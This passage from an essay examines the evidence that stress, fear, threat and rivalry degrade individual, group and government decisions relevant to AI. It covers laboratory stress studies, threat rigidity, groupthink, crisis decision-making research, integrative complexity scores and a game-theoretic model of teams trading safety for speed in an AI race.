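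These figures can replace the invented one in the example of the eleven-member committee. If stress lowered each member's chance of being right by 1.7 points, from 60% to 58.3%, the majority's chance of being right would fall from 75% to about 71%. If the members were also short of time and the drop was 4.5 points instead, the majority's chance would fall to about 65%. The figures come from a puzzle about weights, which is very different from a judgement about AI safety. Still, the invented drop to 55% looks roughly right for people who are both stressed and rushed, and too pessimistic for people who are only stressed.

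*Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* (2026) also found that people decide better when they have more time left, but that the decisions they spent longest on were worse than their quick ones, even after the analysis adjusted for difficulty and time pressure. One explanation is that people decide quickly when intuition and analysis agree and slowly when they conflict. If so, long deliberation would be a sign of a hard choice, and a government that takes months over a decision about AI has not necessarily decided well.

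Some experimenters have found no harm from stress. In *Acute stress does not affect economic behavior in the experimental laboratory*, Veszteg, Yamakawa and colleagues (2021) tested 192 students in Tokyo, a larger sample than most. Stressed and unstressed students did not differ significantly in reasoning, ability to predict other players, attitudes to risk, generosity, cooperation or spite, although a further analysis suggested that stressed men were bolder on one measure of risk. Veszteg and colleagues also showed that an earlier finding that stress weakens strategic thinking was fragile. In that experiment, with 60 men, the difference appeared only in the fourth round, and only after the original researchers had dropped six participants.

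George's claim that stress shortens people's horizons matters a great deal because existential risk is a long-term problem, but the laboratory evidence on it is weak. *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (2024) pooled 14 comparisons of whether people prefer a small payment now to a larger one later. Stressed people were 0.18 standard deviations less patient, but the plausible range ran from 0.57 less patient to 0.20 more patient. Despite the paper's title, that range includes a fairly large effect.

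### Fear and anger

The stress test does not distinguish between emotions, and someone who has just given a humiliating speech may feel frightened, ashamed or furious. Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner studied fear and anger separately in *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001). They reasoned that fear comes with a sense of uncertainty and lack of control, that anger comes with a sense of certainty and control, and that people carry these impressions over to unrelated matters. In their experiments, fearful people expected bad outcomes and avoided risks, while angry people resembled happy people in being optimistic and taking risks.

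Lerner and colleagues tested how fear and anger affected Americans' judgement of risk after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They surveyed 973 people aged 13 to 88 that November. They ran pilot tests to find news clips that would evoke fear or anger, according to their own account in Schneier on Security's *Security Perception* (2008). *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (2003) reports that fear raised people's estimates of the risk and their plans for precautions, while anger lowered both. Men gave less pessimistic estimates than women, and differences in emotion accounted for 60 to 80% of that gap. Angry people also supported tougher policies, according to ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003). In a related experiment, described in *Emotion Priming and Attributions for Terrorism*, Small, Lerner and Fischhoff found that angry people named more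 causes of the attacks than sad people did.

None of this shows who judged better. *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (The Washington Post, 2003) reports that people, on average, put their own chance of being directly affected by terrorism in the next year at 20% and the average American's at 48%. Because the sample was representative, the two numbers should have been about equal. Even the lower one would have been right only if terrorism had directly affected more than fifty million people. Anger therefore made people's estimates more accurate by lowering them, but only because they started far too high. Lowering people's estimates in August 2001 would have made them even less prepared. An emotion can change an estimate without adding any information, so whether it helps depends on the person's starting estimate. If most people underestimate the dangers of AI, some fear could make their estimates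 more accurate.

Fear makes people modestly more cautious on average. *The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) combined 136 results from 9,544 participants. Fear correlated with caution, meaning higher estimates of risk or less risk-taking, at 0.22, so it accounted for about 5% of the differences in caution between people. The correlation was stronger in people with clinical anxiety and in decisions with real rewards. Individual results ranged from −0.52 to 0.84, and in a few studies frightened people took significantly more risks. Caution was no greater in studies that produced more fear, so it is hard to say how much fear is too much.

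Wake and colleagues looked only at fear that had nothing to do with the decision, such as fear from a film before a gamble. Worry about a war would be this kind of fear if it distorted a decision about AI. Fear of AI itself is different, because it may reflect something the person knows. There is also some evidence that fear does not affect every judgement of risk. *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) found that Americans' estimates of terrorism risks, but not of routine risks such as other violent crime, depended on whether they lived within 100 miles of the site.

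A recent replication supports only part of Lerner and Keltner's account. Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, surveyed 780 Americans online about their usual emotions. More fearful people were less optimistic about their futures (a correlation of −0.39) but no less willing to gamble when choosing between responses to a hypothetical pandemic (−0.03). Angrier people were slightly more willing to gamble.

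Angrier people were slightly less optimistic overall, and anger was linked to more optimism only after Lu and colleagues adjusted for how fearful and happy people were. Even then, angrier people were more pessimistic about bad events such as cancer or a car accident. Since an AI catastrophe is also a bad event, this weakens the idea that an angry public would play down the danger. However, Lu and colleagues did not repeat the experiment in which Lerner and Keltner made people angry, and momentary anger may affect judgement differently from a person's usual temper.

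### Anxious people look for information

Political scientists have a more favourable view of anxiety. George Marcus, Russell Neuman and Michael MacKuen argued in *Affective Intelligence and Political Judgment* (2000) that people rely on habit for most political decisions, and reasonably so. Anxiety signals that something is new or wrong, which interrupts the habit and leads people to pay attention and learn. In surveys from American presidential elections, anxious voters relied less on party loyalty and more on the candidates' policies and personal qualities. If this is right, a population that is never anxious will go on voting as it always has, whatever happens with AI.

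Jonathan Ladd and Gabriel Lenz argued in 2008 that voters in these surveys may have turned against a candidate first and then reported feeling anxious about him. If so, the anxiety did not cause any fresh thinking. Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides whom to make anxious.

In one such experiment, described in *Anxious Politics* (2015), Bethany Albertson and Shana Gadarian made some participants anxious about immigration, then let everyone browse a mock news site with both threatening and unthreatening stories on the subject. The anxious participants read more of the threatening stories, remembered more of them and agreed with them more. Their anxiety led them to seek information, as Marcus and his colleagues would predict, but the information they took in was one-sided.

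Selective reading of this kind can still improve judgement if the reader knew almost nothing before, or if the threatening stories are accurate. But if anxious people all read the same alarming reports, they will tend to make the same mistakes. An anxious public might learn more than a calm one if its newspapers are good, but it could end up worse informed than people who read nothing if it gets its news from propagandists.

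### Living through war

Economists have measured the effects of war by offering people in war-torn places choices with real money at stake. Maarten Voors and colleagues did this in 35 communities in Burundi after a long civil war (*Violent Conflict and Behavior*, 2012). They found that people who had been exposed to violence were more generous to their neighbours, more willing to take risks and less patient. Risk-taking and impatience are worrying traits in anyone who has to decide about a dangerous technology with distant consequences.

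*Violence and Risk Preference* (2014), by Michael Callen and colleagues, found a different effect in Afghanistan. The researchers asked some people to recall a frightening event before choosing between gambles, and used military records to measure past violence nearby. People generally gave up more money for a certain outcome than their choices between uncertain ones would justify. This preference for certainty was stronger in people who had both lived near violence and just recalled something frightening. In Burundi, by contrast, war seems to have made people bolder. The two studies measured different things in different countries, and together they do not support a general claim that war makes people reckless or timid.

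The evidence on cooperation is more consistent. In *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (2016), Michal Bauer and colleagues reviewed nearly twenty studies with data from more than 40 countries. People with more exposure to violence tended to join more community groups and behave more generously in experiments, sometimes years afterwards. This is a serious problem for the view that war simply damages people's ability to act together. But the extra goodwill seemed to go mainly to people's own group. An agreement on AI between rival governments requires cooperation with outsiders, which war may not encourage and may even make harder.

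Short-term stress may have a similar effect. Setionago (2026) reported research in *A new study explains why stress makes us both cooperative and defensive* in which stressed people could cooperate with potential allies while becoming more defensive towards whoever caused the stress. In *The Effects of Social Context and Acute Stress on Decision Making*, stressed participants gambled more money than others but entrusted less to a partner. A negotiator under strain might therefore work well with her own team but misread the other delegation.

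The war studies mostly compare people who suffered more violence with people in the same country who suffered less. This comparison would not show any effect the war had on everybody, through censorship, propaganda or a general hatred of the enemy.

### From students to leaders

George and Holsti warned in 1975 that the laboratory evidence comes mainly from students, who are younger and less experienced than political leaders. The participants usually worked alone on simple tasks, whereas leaders have advisers and organisations to support and correct them. Most people who reach high office have already learned to cope with difficult decisions, and few break down. These differences suggest that experiments exaggerate how much a given amount of stress would impair the judgement of a president or the head of an AI company.

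But leaders may face far more stress than any experimenter could ethically impose. A laboratory stress test takes about 15 minutes. An international crisis can last for weeks, with little sleep, and it threatens the leader's career and self-respect as well as the country. Experiments therefore provide evidence mostly about the left and middle of George's curve, and very little about the severe stress that worries people most.

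Within that range, premise 1 holds in a limited form. Mild stress does little damage on its own and somewhat more when people are short of time. The clearest losses are in working memory and flexible thinking. Mild fear makes people expect worse outcomes, which improves their judgement if they were complacent and worsens it if they were already alarmed. Anger is probably more dangerous than fear where boldness would do harm, although its effect on estimates of danger is uncertain after the replication. Severe and prolonged stress likely does much more harm, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal.

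Several anecdotes describe leaders struggling to function under severe stress. Stalin apparently became depressed for a time after Germany invaded in 1941, and the British prime minister Anthony Eden came close to collapse after the Suez invasion failed in 1956. In 1984 a former official told George that two important members of President Kennedy's advisory group had been unable to cope during the Cuban Missile Crisis and had become passive and stopped doing their jobs. Their colleagues took over their duties, and most historians think the group performed well.

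## How groups and governments decide under threat

A group can protect its decisions from its members' weaknesses, as President Kennedy's advisers did during the Cuban Missile Crisis. It can also amplify those weaknesses if everyone follows the most frightened person in the room. The second premise of the calm thesis is that the harm threat does to individuals' judgment usually carries over to groups, so threatened cabinets, legislatures and company boards decide worse than calm ones.

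### Threat rigidity

In 1981, the management scholars Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton argued that when people expect harm to their vital interests, they take in less information and leave control to fewer people. Both changes push them towards whatever response they know best. Staw and his colleagues called this threat rigidity, and thought it affected individuals, groups and whole organisations in much the same way.

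Suppose an AI company learns that a competitor is about to release a much better model. The head of research, under stress, reads about the competitor and little else, and her first idea is the plan that worked last time. Her team wants to agree quickly, so it plays down the one engineer's objections and defers to its senior members. Urgent messages overload the company's usual channels. Top managers take back decisions they used to delegate, add formal procedures and cut spending on anything that doesn't help with the immediate problem. Much of this would probably feel like loyalty and decisiveness to the people involved.

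In the committee of eleven, threat rigidity would therefore damage the members' competence and their independence at once.

Staw and his colleagues called rigidity two-edged because it can help an organisation survive or make it more likely to die. Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a summary of their paper of the same title, stresses that falling back on habit may be the right response when conditions change gradually. A hospital facing its fifth winter flu surge should probably do what worked in the fourth, and putting one person in charge saves time. But when conditions have changed so much that the old lessons no longer apply, rigidity leads the organisation to put more effort into the wrong response.

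Some decisions about AI resemble older ones. For example, a government with a competent export-control office can reasonably use it to control AI chips. But no government has a practised response to a system that outperforms its advisers, and rigidity would do the most harm in decisions of that kind.

A group's response also depends on where it thinks the threat comes from. Staw and his colleagues predicted that a group would unite against an outside threat it thought it could beat. If the group blamed its own failings, or expected to lose, they predicted that cohesion would fall, dissent would appear and leaders would lose control. If they were right, a company that feared a foreign competitor would tend to silence its critics, while a company that feared its own model might hear more from them. Fear of the technology could therefore make a group more open to objections, which is a problem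 for any version of the calm thesis that treats all fear alike.

This was a proposal that Staw and his colleagues based on other people's research. Much of their evidence on individuals dated from the 1940s and 1950s. They admitted that their conclusions were more speculative than they would have liked because the studies used "threat" and "control" in somewhat different senses.

In 1985, Deborah Gladstein and Nora Reilly tested the proposal by putting 24 groups through a management simulation called the Tycoon Game and varying how much threat they faced. Threat restricted the groups' use of information, as Staw and his colleagues had predicted, but influence did not become concentrated in fewer people. Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, found that both the leaders and the members of small groups became more receptive to information from others under stress.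 Ordinary members could just have been deferring, but the theory predicts that leaders would listen less.

The evidence that threat makes groups use less information is stronger than the evidence that it makes them follow one person. That would be fairly good news for the committee of eleven, which does worst when fear reduces both its members' competence and their independence.

Other experiments have linked threat to poor thinking in groups. *Perceived Threat, Cohesion, and Group Problem Solving in Intergroup Conflict* describes a simulation in which groups clashed over values and competed for scarce resources. Groups whose sense of threat rose sharply became worse at solving problems, whether or not they also became more cohesive. This is only a correlation, though, and the effect may run the other way, because a group that is handling a conflict badly has good reason to feel more threatened.

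*Why a threat state during a task conflict may be detrimental* reports three studies that compared threat with challenge. Psychologists call people threatened when a task seems to demand more than they can manage, and challenged when they think they can manage it. During a disagreement, group members who felt threatened clung more tightly to their first opinions and handled information with more bias than those who felt challenged. The challenged members were not relaxed, and the task still mattered to them. Believing that a good answer is within reach seems to help, as it does for Janis and Mann's vigilant decision-maker.

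Evidence from whole organisations is harder to get, because researchers can't randomly choose which companies face a threat. Amabile and Conti (1999), in *Changes in the work environment for creativity*, followed a large high-technology firm before, during and after it cut its workforce. Creativity fell during the cuts and partly recovered afterwards. Most of the working conditions that support creativity also worsened during the cuts. This fits the theory, although losing colleagues could reduce creativity even if nobody were afraid.

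The theory is more than four decades old and popular, but poorly tested. *Old Habits Die Hard*, a 2025 review in the *Journal of Management* by DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, concluded that researchers had often strayed from the theory's assumptions and core arguments and had done little to develop it. The review called for work on which threats produce rigidity, under what conditions, and how the effects unfold over time. Predicting how an AI company would behave under threat would require the same information.

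### Groupthink

In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the psychologist Irving Janis argued that a close-knit group can decide badly because its members care so much about agreeing that they stop testing their plans. One of his main examples was Kennedy's decision to support an invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961. Several advisers had doubts but mostly kept them to themselves, and the invasion collapsed within three days.

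Janis saw cohesion as the main cause of groupthink. Staw and his colleagues noticed that every case he had built the theory on also involved an outside threat, so threat might have started the groupthink. They cited an experiment in which greater cohesion had not made decisions worse. If they were right, the disasters Janis studied are evidence for premise 2.

But the missile crisis, which Janis used as an example of how to avoid groupthink, makes this harder to believe. It came eighteen months after the Bay of Pigs and involved many of the same men. The threat was far greater, yet by most accounts they decided much better. Kennedy had changed how the group worked. He stayed away from some meetings so that people would speak freely, brought in outside experts, and had smaller groups write up rival plans. Two decisions are weak evidence, but they suggest that good organisation can more than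 offset the effect of much greater danger on a group's decisions.

Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992) report in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* that laboratory studies have given groupthink only weak support. In their own experiments, they made groups feel cohesive by giving them labels and then threatened the members' self-esteem. These groups made poor decisions. The theory suggests that symptoms of groupthink should depend on the combination of cohesion and threat, but the symptoms members reported did not. Groups under the same conditions did better when they had a ready-made excuse for failing.

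The excuse made failure reflect less badly on the group but left the problem just as hard, so the harm seems to have come from members protecting a good opinion of themselves. This kind of threat would be common even in a peaceful world. The staff of an AI company that prides itself on safety might feel it whenever somebody reports a fault in their model.

### Good process and good outcomes

Laboratory groups have little at stake, so some researchers have studied decisions that presidents actually made. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, examined 19 crises that American presidents faced between 1945 and 1975. They checked each one for seven symptoms of bad decision-making, which Janis and Mann had listed ten years earlier. In plain terms, the decision-makers:

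- leave out obvious options;
- leave out important aims;
- fail to examine the risks of the option they prefer;
- search poorly for information;
- favour information that supports what they already want;
- never return to options they rejected early on;
- make no detailed plans for carrying out the decision, or for what to do if it goes wrong.

Outside experts rated how each crisis had affected American interests and international conflict. Crises with more symptoms tended to turn out worse on both counts, which is evidence that a good process tends to produce good outcomes.

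Other explanations are possible. An easy crisis may leave room for a careful process and end well whatever anyone does. Historians who know a decision ended in disaster may also look harder for signs of carelessness, and Herek and colleagues relied on accounts by historians and participants.

Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, used new evidence to re-examine the missile crisis, the best documented of the study's 19 cases. He concluded that the sources behind the original rating were incomplete, and he questioned both the study's conclusions and its standards for a good process. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* describes why the early sources were unreliable. The first insider accounts portrayed a heroic president and his brother making the aggressive Soviets back down. A second wave, from the 1970s, did less to promote Kennedy's legacy but still claimed victory.

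Herek, Janis and Huth defended their study in the same journal that year, in a reply whose title accused Welch of "major errors". One wrong rating out of 19 would probably not have overturned their result. Welch's criticism is more serious if the best-documented case was typical, since the records of the other 18 were thinner. Random mistakes in the ratings would have made the link between process and outcome look weaker than it was. But flattering accounts of successes can produce a link that doesn't exist, because they make the process look good whenever the outcome was good.

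What historians now know about the missile crisis supports some of Welch's doubts about the standards. On the evening of 27 October, Kennedy and a few advisers agreed to promise the Soviets privately that American missiles would leave Turkey, without telling the rest of the advisory group. This secrecy was a fault by the standards of open discussion, but the promise may have helped to end the crisis. The advisers had also discussed using practice depth charges to signal to Soviet submarines, without knowing that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes. They could not have learned this through careful deliberation, and the crew of one submarine, the B-59, nearly fired its nuclear torpedo.

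Even the length of the Cuban Missile Crisis is open to argument. The Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* recounts how the two governments went on arguing privately for some weeks about inspections and Soviet bombers in Cuba. Dobbs's *Why We Should Still Study the Cuban Missile Crisis* notes that some scholars doubt whether the episode offers much guidance to leaders today.

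Still, the deliberations suggest that time mattered. On the first day most of the group favoured an air strike. Because they kept the discovery of the missiles secret, they had almost a week to argue before they settled on a naval blockade. Kennedy said afterwards that they would probably have chosen less prudently if they had been forced to act in the first 24 hours.

### Does stress make governments decide worse?

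The study of 19 crises links a good process to good outcomes, but premise 2 also needs a link from threat to a bad process. Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, looked for both links in 31 cases from 1975 to 1993. They used detailed histories of each case to code how much stress and time pressure the decision-makers were under, how the group was structured, and how well it handled information. Twenty-one foreign-policy experts rated how each decision affected the country's interests and the level of international conflict.

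Stress and time pressure had hardly any effect on either outcome or on how well the groups handled information. Group structure and information handling were each significantly related to both outcomes.

This result is the hardest for the calm thesis because it suggests that a well-run group in a dangerous world would decide better than a badly run group in a peaceful one. If so, someone who wanted better decisions about AI would do best to ask who is in the room, whether the leader reveals a preference too early, and whether anyone has the job of collecting objections. Fixing problems like these would improve decisions far more directly than making the world peaceful.

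Defenders of the calm thesis can reasonably reply that all 31 cases were serious foreign-policy decisions. The study therefore provides a lot of evidence about how tense situations differ from one another, but very little about how they differ from calm ones. Tension could seem to matter little among these cases even if calm would improve decisions.

Schafer and Crichlow could easily have missed a substantial effect of stress if it varied much less among their 31 cases than among government decisions in general. As a rough calculation, suppose that stress and quality had a correlation of −0.4 across all government decisions, calm ones included, and that stress varied only a third as much among the 31 cases. The correlation within those cases would then be only about −0.14. With so few cases, a correlation usually has to reach about 0.36 in either direction to count as statistically significant.

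As George warned, stress is also harder to judge from a written history than a committee's structure is. An inaccurate measure tends to make an effect look smaller, so the comparison probably understated the effect of stress somewhat.

Hostility might also harm decisions slowly, by changing how governments organise themselves. Years of rivalry might leave a president with a smaller circle, more secrecy and advisers chosen for loyalty. A study like this one would then attribute poor decisions to the group's structure, without showing that rivalry had produced it. But rivalry can improve organisation too. The United States created its National Security Council, which coordinates advice to the president, in 1947, as the Cold War was beginning.

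Both replies show only that these 31 cases cannot rule out that calm helps, and the positive finding about how groups are built still stands. Keller, Yang and James (2022) found something similar in *Decision-Making in U.S. Foreign Policy Crises*, which covers every American case in a large database of international crises and so, like the 31 cases, includes only crises. The president's traits, the way advisers were organised and the political situation all affected how severe American violence was and how central it was to the response, even after allowing for the type of conflict and the difference in power.

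Some organisations have had to learn to decide well in danger because their work is dangerous even when the world is calm. Plotnick, Turoff and Van Den Eede (2009), in *Reexamining threat rigidity*, argued that these organisations' methods can reduce rigidity in emergencies. One is crew resource management, which airlines use to train junior officers to speak up and captains to listen to them. Another is looking for early signs of trouble, as crews do in "high-reliability organisations" such as aircraft carriers, where a small mistake can kill people. If these methods work for governments and AI companies, they would partly substitute for calm, which would then mainly help groups that had not adopted them.

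### Measuring how leaders think

Studies of whole crises depend on historians' judgement of how well a group worked. Researchers can avoid relying on that judgement by measuring integrative complexity in what leaders said or wrote at the time. *Assessing integrative complexity at a distance* (Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock, 2003) explains that a text scores higher if it treats more than one viewpoint as legitimate, and higher still if it connects them, for example by describing a trade-off. Scorers rate each paragraph from 1 to 7, and these invented remarks about a medical AI system show roughly what they look for.

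| Score | What the paragraph contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One viewpoint, with no exceptions | "The system is safe, and everyone who understands it agrees." |
| 3 | Two or more legitimate viewpoints, unconnected | "Releasing it now would help patients. Waiting would give us time to find faults." |
| 5 | A clear connection between the viewpoints | "Each month of testing finds fewer faults and costs patients just as much, so we should stop when the cost outweighs the benefit." |
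| 7 | A wider framework that explains the connections | "How long each company tests depends on how long its rivals do. A rule for all of them would change what each gains by waiting, and so the balance between patients and faults." |

The even numbers are for paragraphs that fall in between. The score rates how people think, regardless of their position, so someone who wants to ban the system could score as high as someone who wants to release it.

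*Conceptual/integrative complexity* (Suedfeld, Tetlock and Streufert, 1992) describes how researchers try to keep the scoring fair. One person picks paragraphs at random and removes anything that would identify the speaker or the occasion, and another scores them. Scorers qualify by reaching 85% agreement with an expert, usually after a workshop of up to two weeks. Speechwriters seem to distort the scores less than one might expect, since Canadian prime ministers' prepared and spontaneous speeches had the same average complexity.

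Haste is a more serious problem. People score lower when they have little time to plan, and lower in speech than in writing. A drop in a leader's score during a crisis could therefore mean only that the leader had an hour to draft a message that would normally have taken a day. That would still be a harmful effect of the crisis, but a much less serious one than a breakdown in judgement.

### Complexity before wars

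Suedfeld and Tetlock (1977), in *Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises*, scored the complexity of leaders' messages from five crises. The crises of 1914 and 1950 led to the First World War and the Korean War, while those of 1911, 1948 and 1962 ended peacefully. Messages were significantly less complex in the crises that ended in war. As the climax approached, complexity fell in the 1914 crisis and rose in the 1962 crisis.

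Five crises are a small sample, so even a perfect split, in which both crises that led to war scored lower than the other three, would occur by chance one time in ten. But Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock also cited research that found Israeli and Arab speeches at the United Nations became markedly less complex in the few months before major wars in the Middle East.

Researchers could study the missile crisis more closely because they could compare what the Americans said in private with what they told the public. *The Integrative Complexity of American Decision Makers in The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Guttieri, Wallace and Suedfeld, 1995) found that Kennedy's team maintained moderate complexity even in the most dangerous moments, and that their private remarks were significantly more complex than their public ones. The "hawks", who are supposed to have wanted force, scored about the same as the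 "doves", so complexity did not predict which policy a person preferred.

Leaders speak differently in private and in public, so any study based on speeches may misjudge how they think. A president who tells the nation that the enemy must back down may have privately considered the enemy's point of view that same morning.

Researchers usually explain changes in complexity in two ways. In the "cognitive manager" account, people think harder when a problem is important and they have the time and energy for it. In the "disruptive stress" account, severe and prolonged strain wears them down. Guttieri and colleagues found a pattern that fits both accounts, which together predict something like the inverted U.

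The Confederate general Robert E. Lee is an example of the second. His complexity fell from 4.60 at Antietam in 1862 to 1.50 at Spotsylvania in 1864, when he was short of men and supplies. It jumped as soon as he decided to surrender and stayed high for the rest of his life. Complexity falls less in some people than in others. Andrei Gromyko, the long-serving Soviet foreign minister, kept a relatively high level during crises in which his colleagues' complexity fell.

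Bradford Morrison has studied far more leaders by using a computer program instead of human scorers. The program starts each paragraph at 1 and adds points for phrases that usually signal complexity, such as "on the other hand". Its scores are a crude substitute for human ones, with an average correlation of only 0.46 in tests on more than 1,300 paragraphs. In *The integrative complexity of the heads of government*, Morrison (2023) used it to score 1.3 million paragraphs from 95 American, British and Russian or Soviet leaders, enough to cover 142 international crises between 1918 and 2019.

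Complexity tended to be low in the two months before a crisis. If Morrison used the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, a fall of half a point was associated with about 70% higher odds of a crisis. But half a point is a large fall on this scale, since averages for whole crises ranged only from 1.29 to 2.58.

The results during crises were more mixed. Complexity was slightly lower (by 0.07 points) in crises that began with violence, but 0.11 points higher when a country faced a threat of grave damage or to its existence. This counts against premise 2, because if threat made leaders' thinking rigid, the greatest threats should have produced the simplest statements. The cognitive manager account fits better, since leaders facing possible destruction have strong reason to think hard.

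### Does simple thinking cause wars?

Morrison has two opposing hypotheses about complexity and violence. One is that complex thinkers are better at finding a settlement because they can see why the other side is afraid. The other is that simple thinkers are better at deterring an attack because opponents believe they will not back down. Morrison's dissertation, *The relationship between political leaders' integrative complexity and the use of violence* (2024), added a second database of confrontations and found more support for the first hypothesis. Lower complexity was associated with heavier reliance on violence, more hostility and more deaths, but had no statistically significant link with who started the violence or how successful the country was. The lack of a clear link with success slightly weakens the case for using complexity as a measure of good judgement.

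The earlier analysis suggests one reason to doubt that simple thinking causes violence. Leaders who showed less complexity in their thinking during a crisis responded more forcefully, but the link was no longer significant once Morrison allowed for how the crisis began and how grave the threat was. An armed attack may make a leader both speak simply and strike back, without either causing the other.

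Leaders may also have decided on war before their speeches change. Suppose a cabinet secretly resolves in June to go to war in August. Its members then have no reason to weigh the alternatives and a strong reason to rally the public. Their speeches become simpler in July and war follows, but simple thinking did not cause it. We would expect complexity to fall a few weeks before a war in this case too.

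Surprise attacks help separate the two explanations, because both countries live through the same tension but only one knows that war is coming. Peter Suedfeld and Susan Bluck examined nine such attacks in 1988. The complexity of the attackers' thinking fell in the weeks or months beforehand, while that of their victims did not fall until the attack came. If tension alone caused the fall, both sides should have changed together. The result suggests that much of the fall reflects a decision already made, although it is also possible that narrower thinking led one side to attack.

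More complex thinking does not always lead to better decisions. Tetlock and colleagues found in 1994 that before the American Civil War, moderates who opposed slavery but also wanted to save the Union scored higher for complexity than radical abolitionists. The moderates had to think about trade-offs because they were torn between two things they valued, but few people today would say they had the better policy. In Morrison's crisis data, the United States scored lowest in the Gulf of Tonkin crisis of 1964, which led to a much larger war in Vietnam. Britain scored highest in 1936, when its government let Germany send troops into the Rhineland. Britain's score was also among the highest for the Munich crisis of 1938, when its government negotiated away part of Czechoslovakia.

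The same difficulty would arise if researchers scored the complexity of what the heads of AI companies say about releasing a new model. If the statements became simpler as the release date approached, pressure might have narrowed the executives' thinking, or they might have finished thinking about the decision earlier.

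## Why rivalry leads to risk even when everyone thinks clearly

The third premise of the calm thesis is that rivalry makes even clear-headed actors accept more risk. This premise is about incentives, so the evidence that some leaders think well under threat does not count against it.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. The teams differ in capability, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions take time and effort. The team with the highest score wins.

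The chance that the winner's AI works safely equals the winner's level of safety, so a winner with a safety of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI itself and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards that rival. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

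Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by 0.2. The follower can win only if its safety is more than 0.2 below the leader's. Say enmity is 0.4 and the leader chooses a safety of 0.7. If the follower accepts defeat, it has a 70% chance of a payoff of 0.6, which is worth 0.42. If it cuts its safety to just under 0.5, it wins and has nearly a 50% chance of a payoff of 1. That is worth almost 0.5, so the follower overtakes. To stay ahead, the leader has to reduce its own safety until the follower would no longer gain by overtaking.

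The general rule takes a little algebra. Call the lead d and the leader's safety s. Accepting defeat is worth s(1 − e) to the follower, and overtaking is worth just under s − d. The follower therefore holds back as long as

s(1 − e) ≥ s − d

which simplifies to s ≤ d/e. The leader can afford a safety of at most d/e, or of 1 if d/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for a race in which everyone knows everyone's capability. With a lead of 0.2, it gives these results:

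| Enmity | Most safety the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

Both teams in this race are calm, see the danger accurately and calculate correctly, yet at the highest enmity they cause a disaster four times out of five. Lower enmity makes them safer without improving their judgement.

The leader's recklessness depends only on the ratio of the lead to enmity. Halving enmity therefore does as much good as doubling the lead, and a policy that doubled both would leave the leader as reckless as before.

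The formula gives the best case, but the same model allows a worse one. If the follower has already given up all precautions, a leader who is 0.2 ahead has to cut its safety to 0.2 to win, however low enmity is. Neither team can then do better by changing its own choice alone. So low enmity makes a safe race possible, but the leader also has to trust the follower to be reasonably careful.

### More teams, and teams that know more

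Armstrong and colleagues also asked how the danger depends on the number of teams and on what they know. Teams might know everyone's capability, only their own, or nobody's. The last case is plausible because AI researchers know what money and staff they have but may not know how hard the remaining problems are.

The table uses their formulas to give the chance of disaster in a race where each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 2. Since safety runs only from 0 to 1, a big advantage in capability can outweigh any difference in precautions.

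| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Only its own | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, since a leader with four rivals is likely to have one of them close behind. The one exception is when teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than precautions. In that case only the weak teams cut corners, and adding teams reduces the danger because a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race.

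More surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. At an enmity of 1, a leader that knows its rival is only 0.05 behind can take almost no precautions without losing its lead, whereas a team that doesn't know where its rivals are gains little, on average, from cutting safety slightly. At the highest enmity, knowing everyone's capability is at least as dangerous as knowing only one's own. But when enmity is low and cutting corners saves a lot of time, knowing everyone's capability can be safer. If capabilities in the table ran from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 2, two teams with an enmity of 0.5 would have a 56% chance of disaster if each knew only its own capability and a 42% chance if each knew both.

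These results complicate one argument for talks between America and China. Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) that former American officials valued such talks partly for what they might reveal about China's advances and weaknesses. In the model, that knowledge can make a hostile race more dangerous. But secrecy makes trust harder to build and agreements harder to reach, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged. Sharing methods for testing AI systems looks safer than sharing information about who is ahead, since it could make precautions easier to take without telling the leader that a rival has almost caught up.

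### What the model assumes

These conclusions follow mathematically from the assumptions, but the assumptions may not fit real AI companies. The most important assumption is that precautions slow a company down. If testing a model properly adds only a week to a year's work, a company gains very little by skipping the tests. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested steering research towards approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage.

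The model also describes a single race with one prize. Real companies release one system after another, and a company that loses the lead in March may regain it in June. That should make losing less serious, unless the companies believe that some future system will give its owner a permanent advantage. This belief may therefore contribute more to a dangerous race than the number of competitors does.

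Everyone in the model also agrees about the danger. If one team underestimates it, that team will cut its precautions further than the formulas predict. Better judgement and lower enmity would then both help, so premises 1 and 3 are less separate in practice than in theory.

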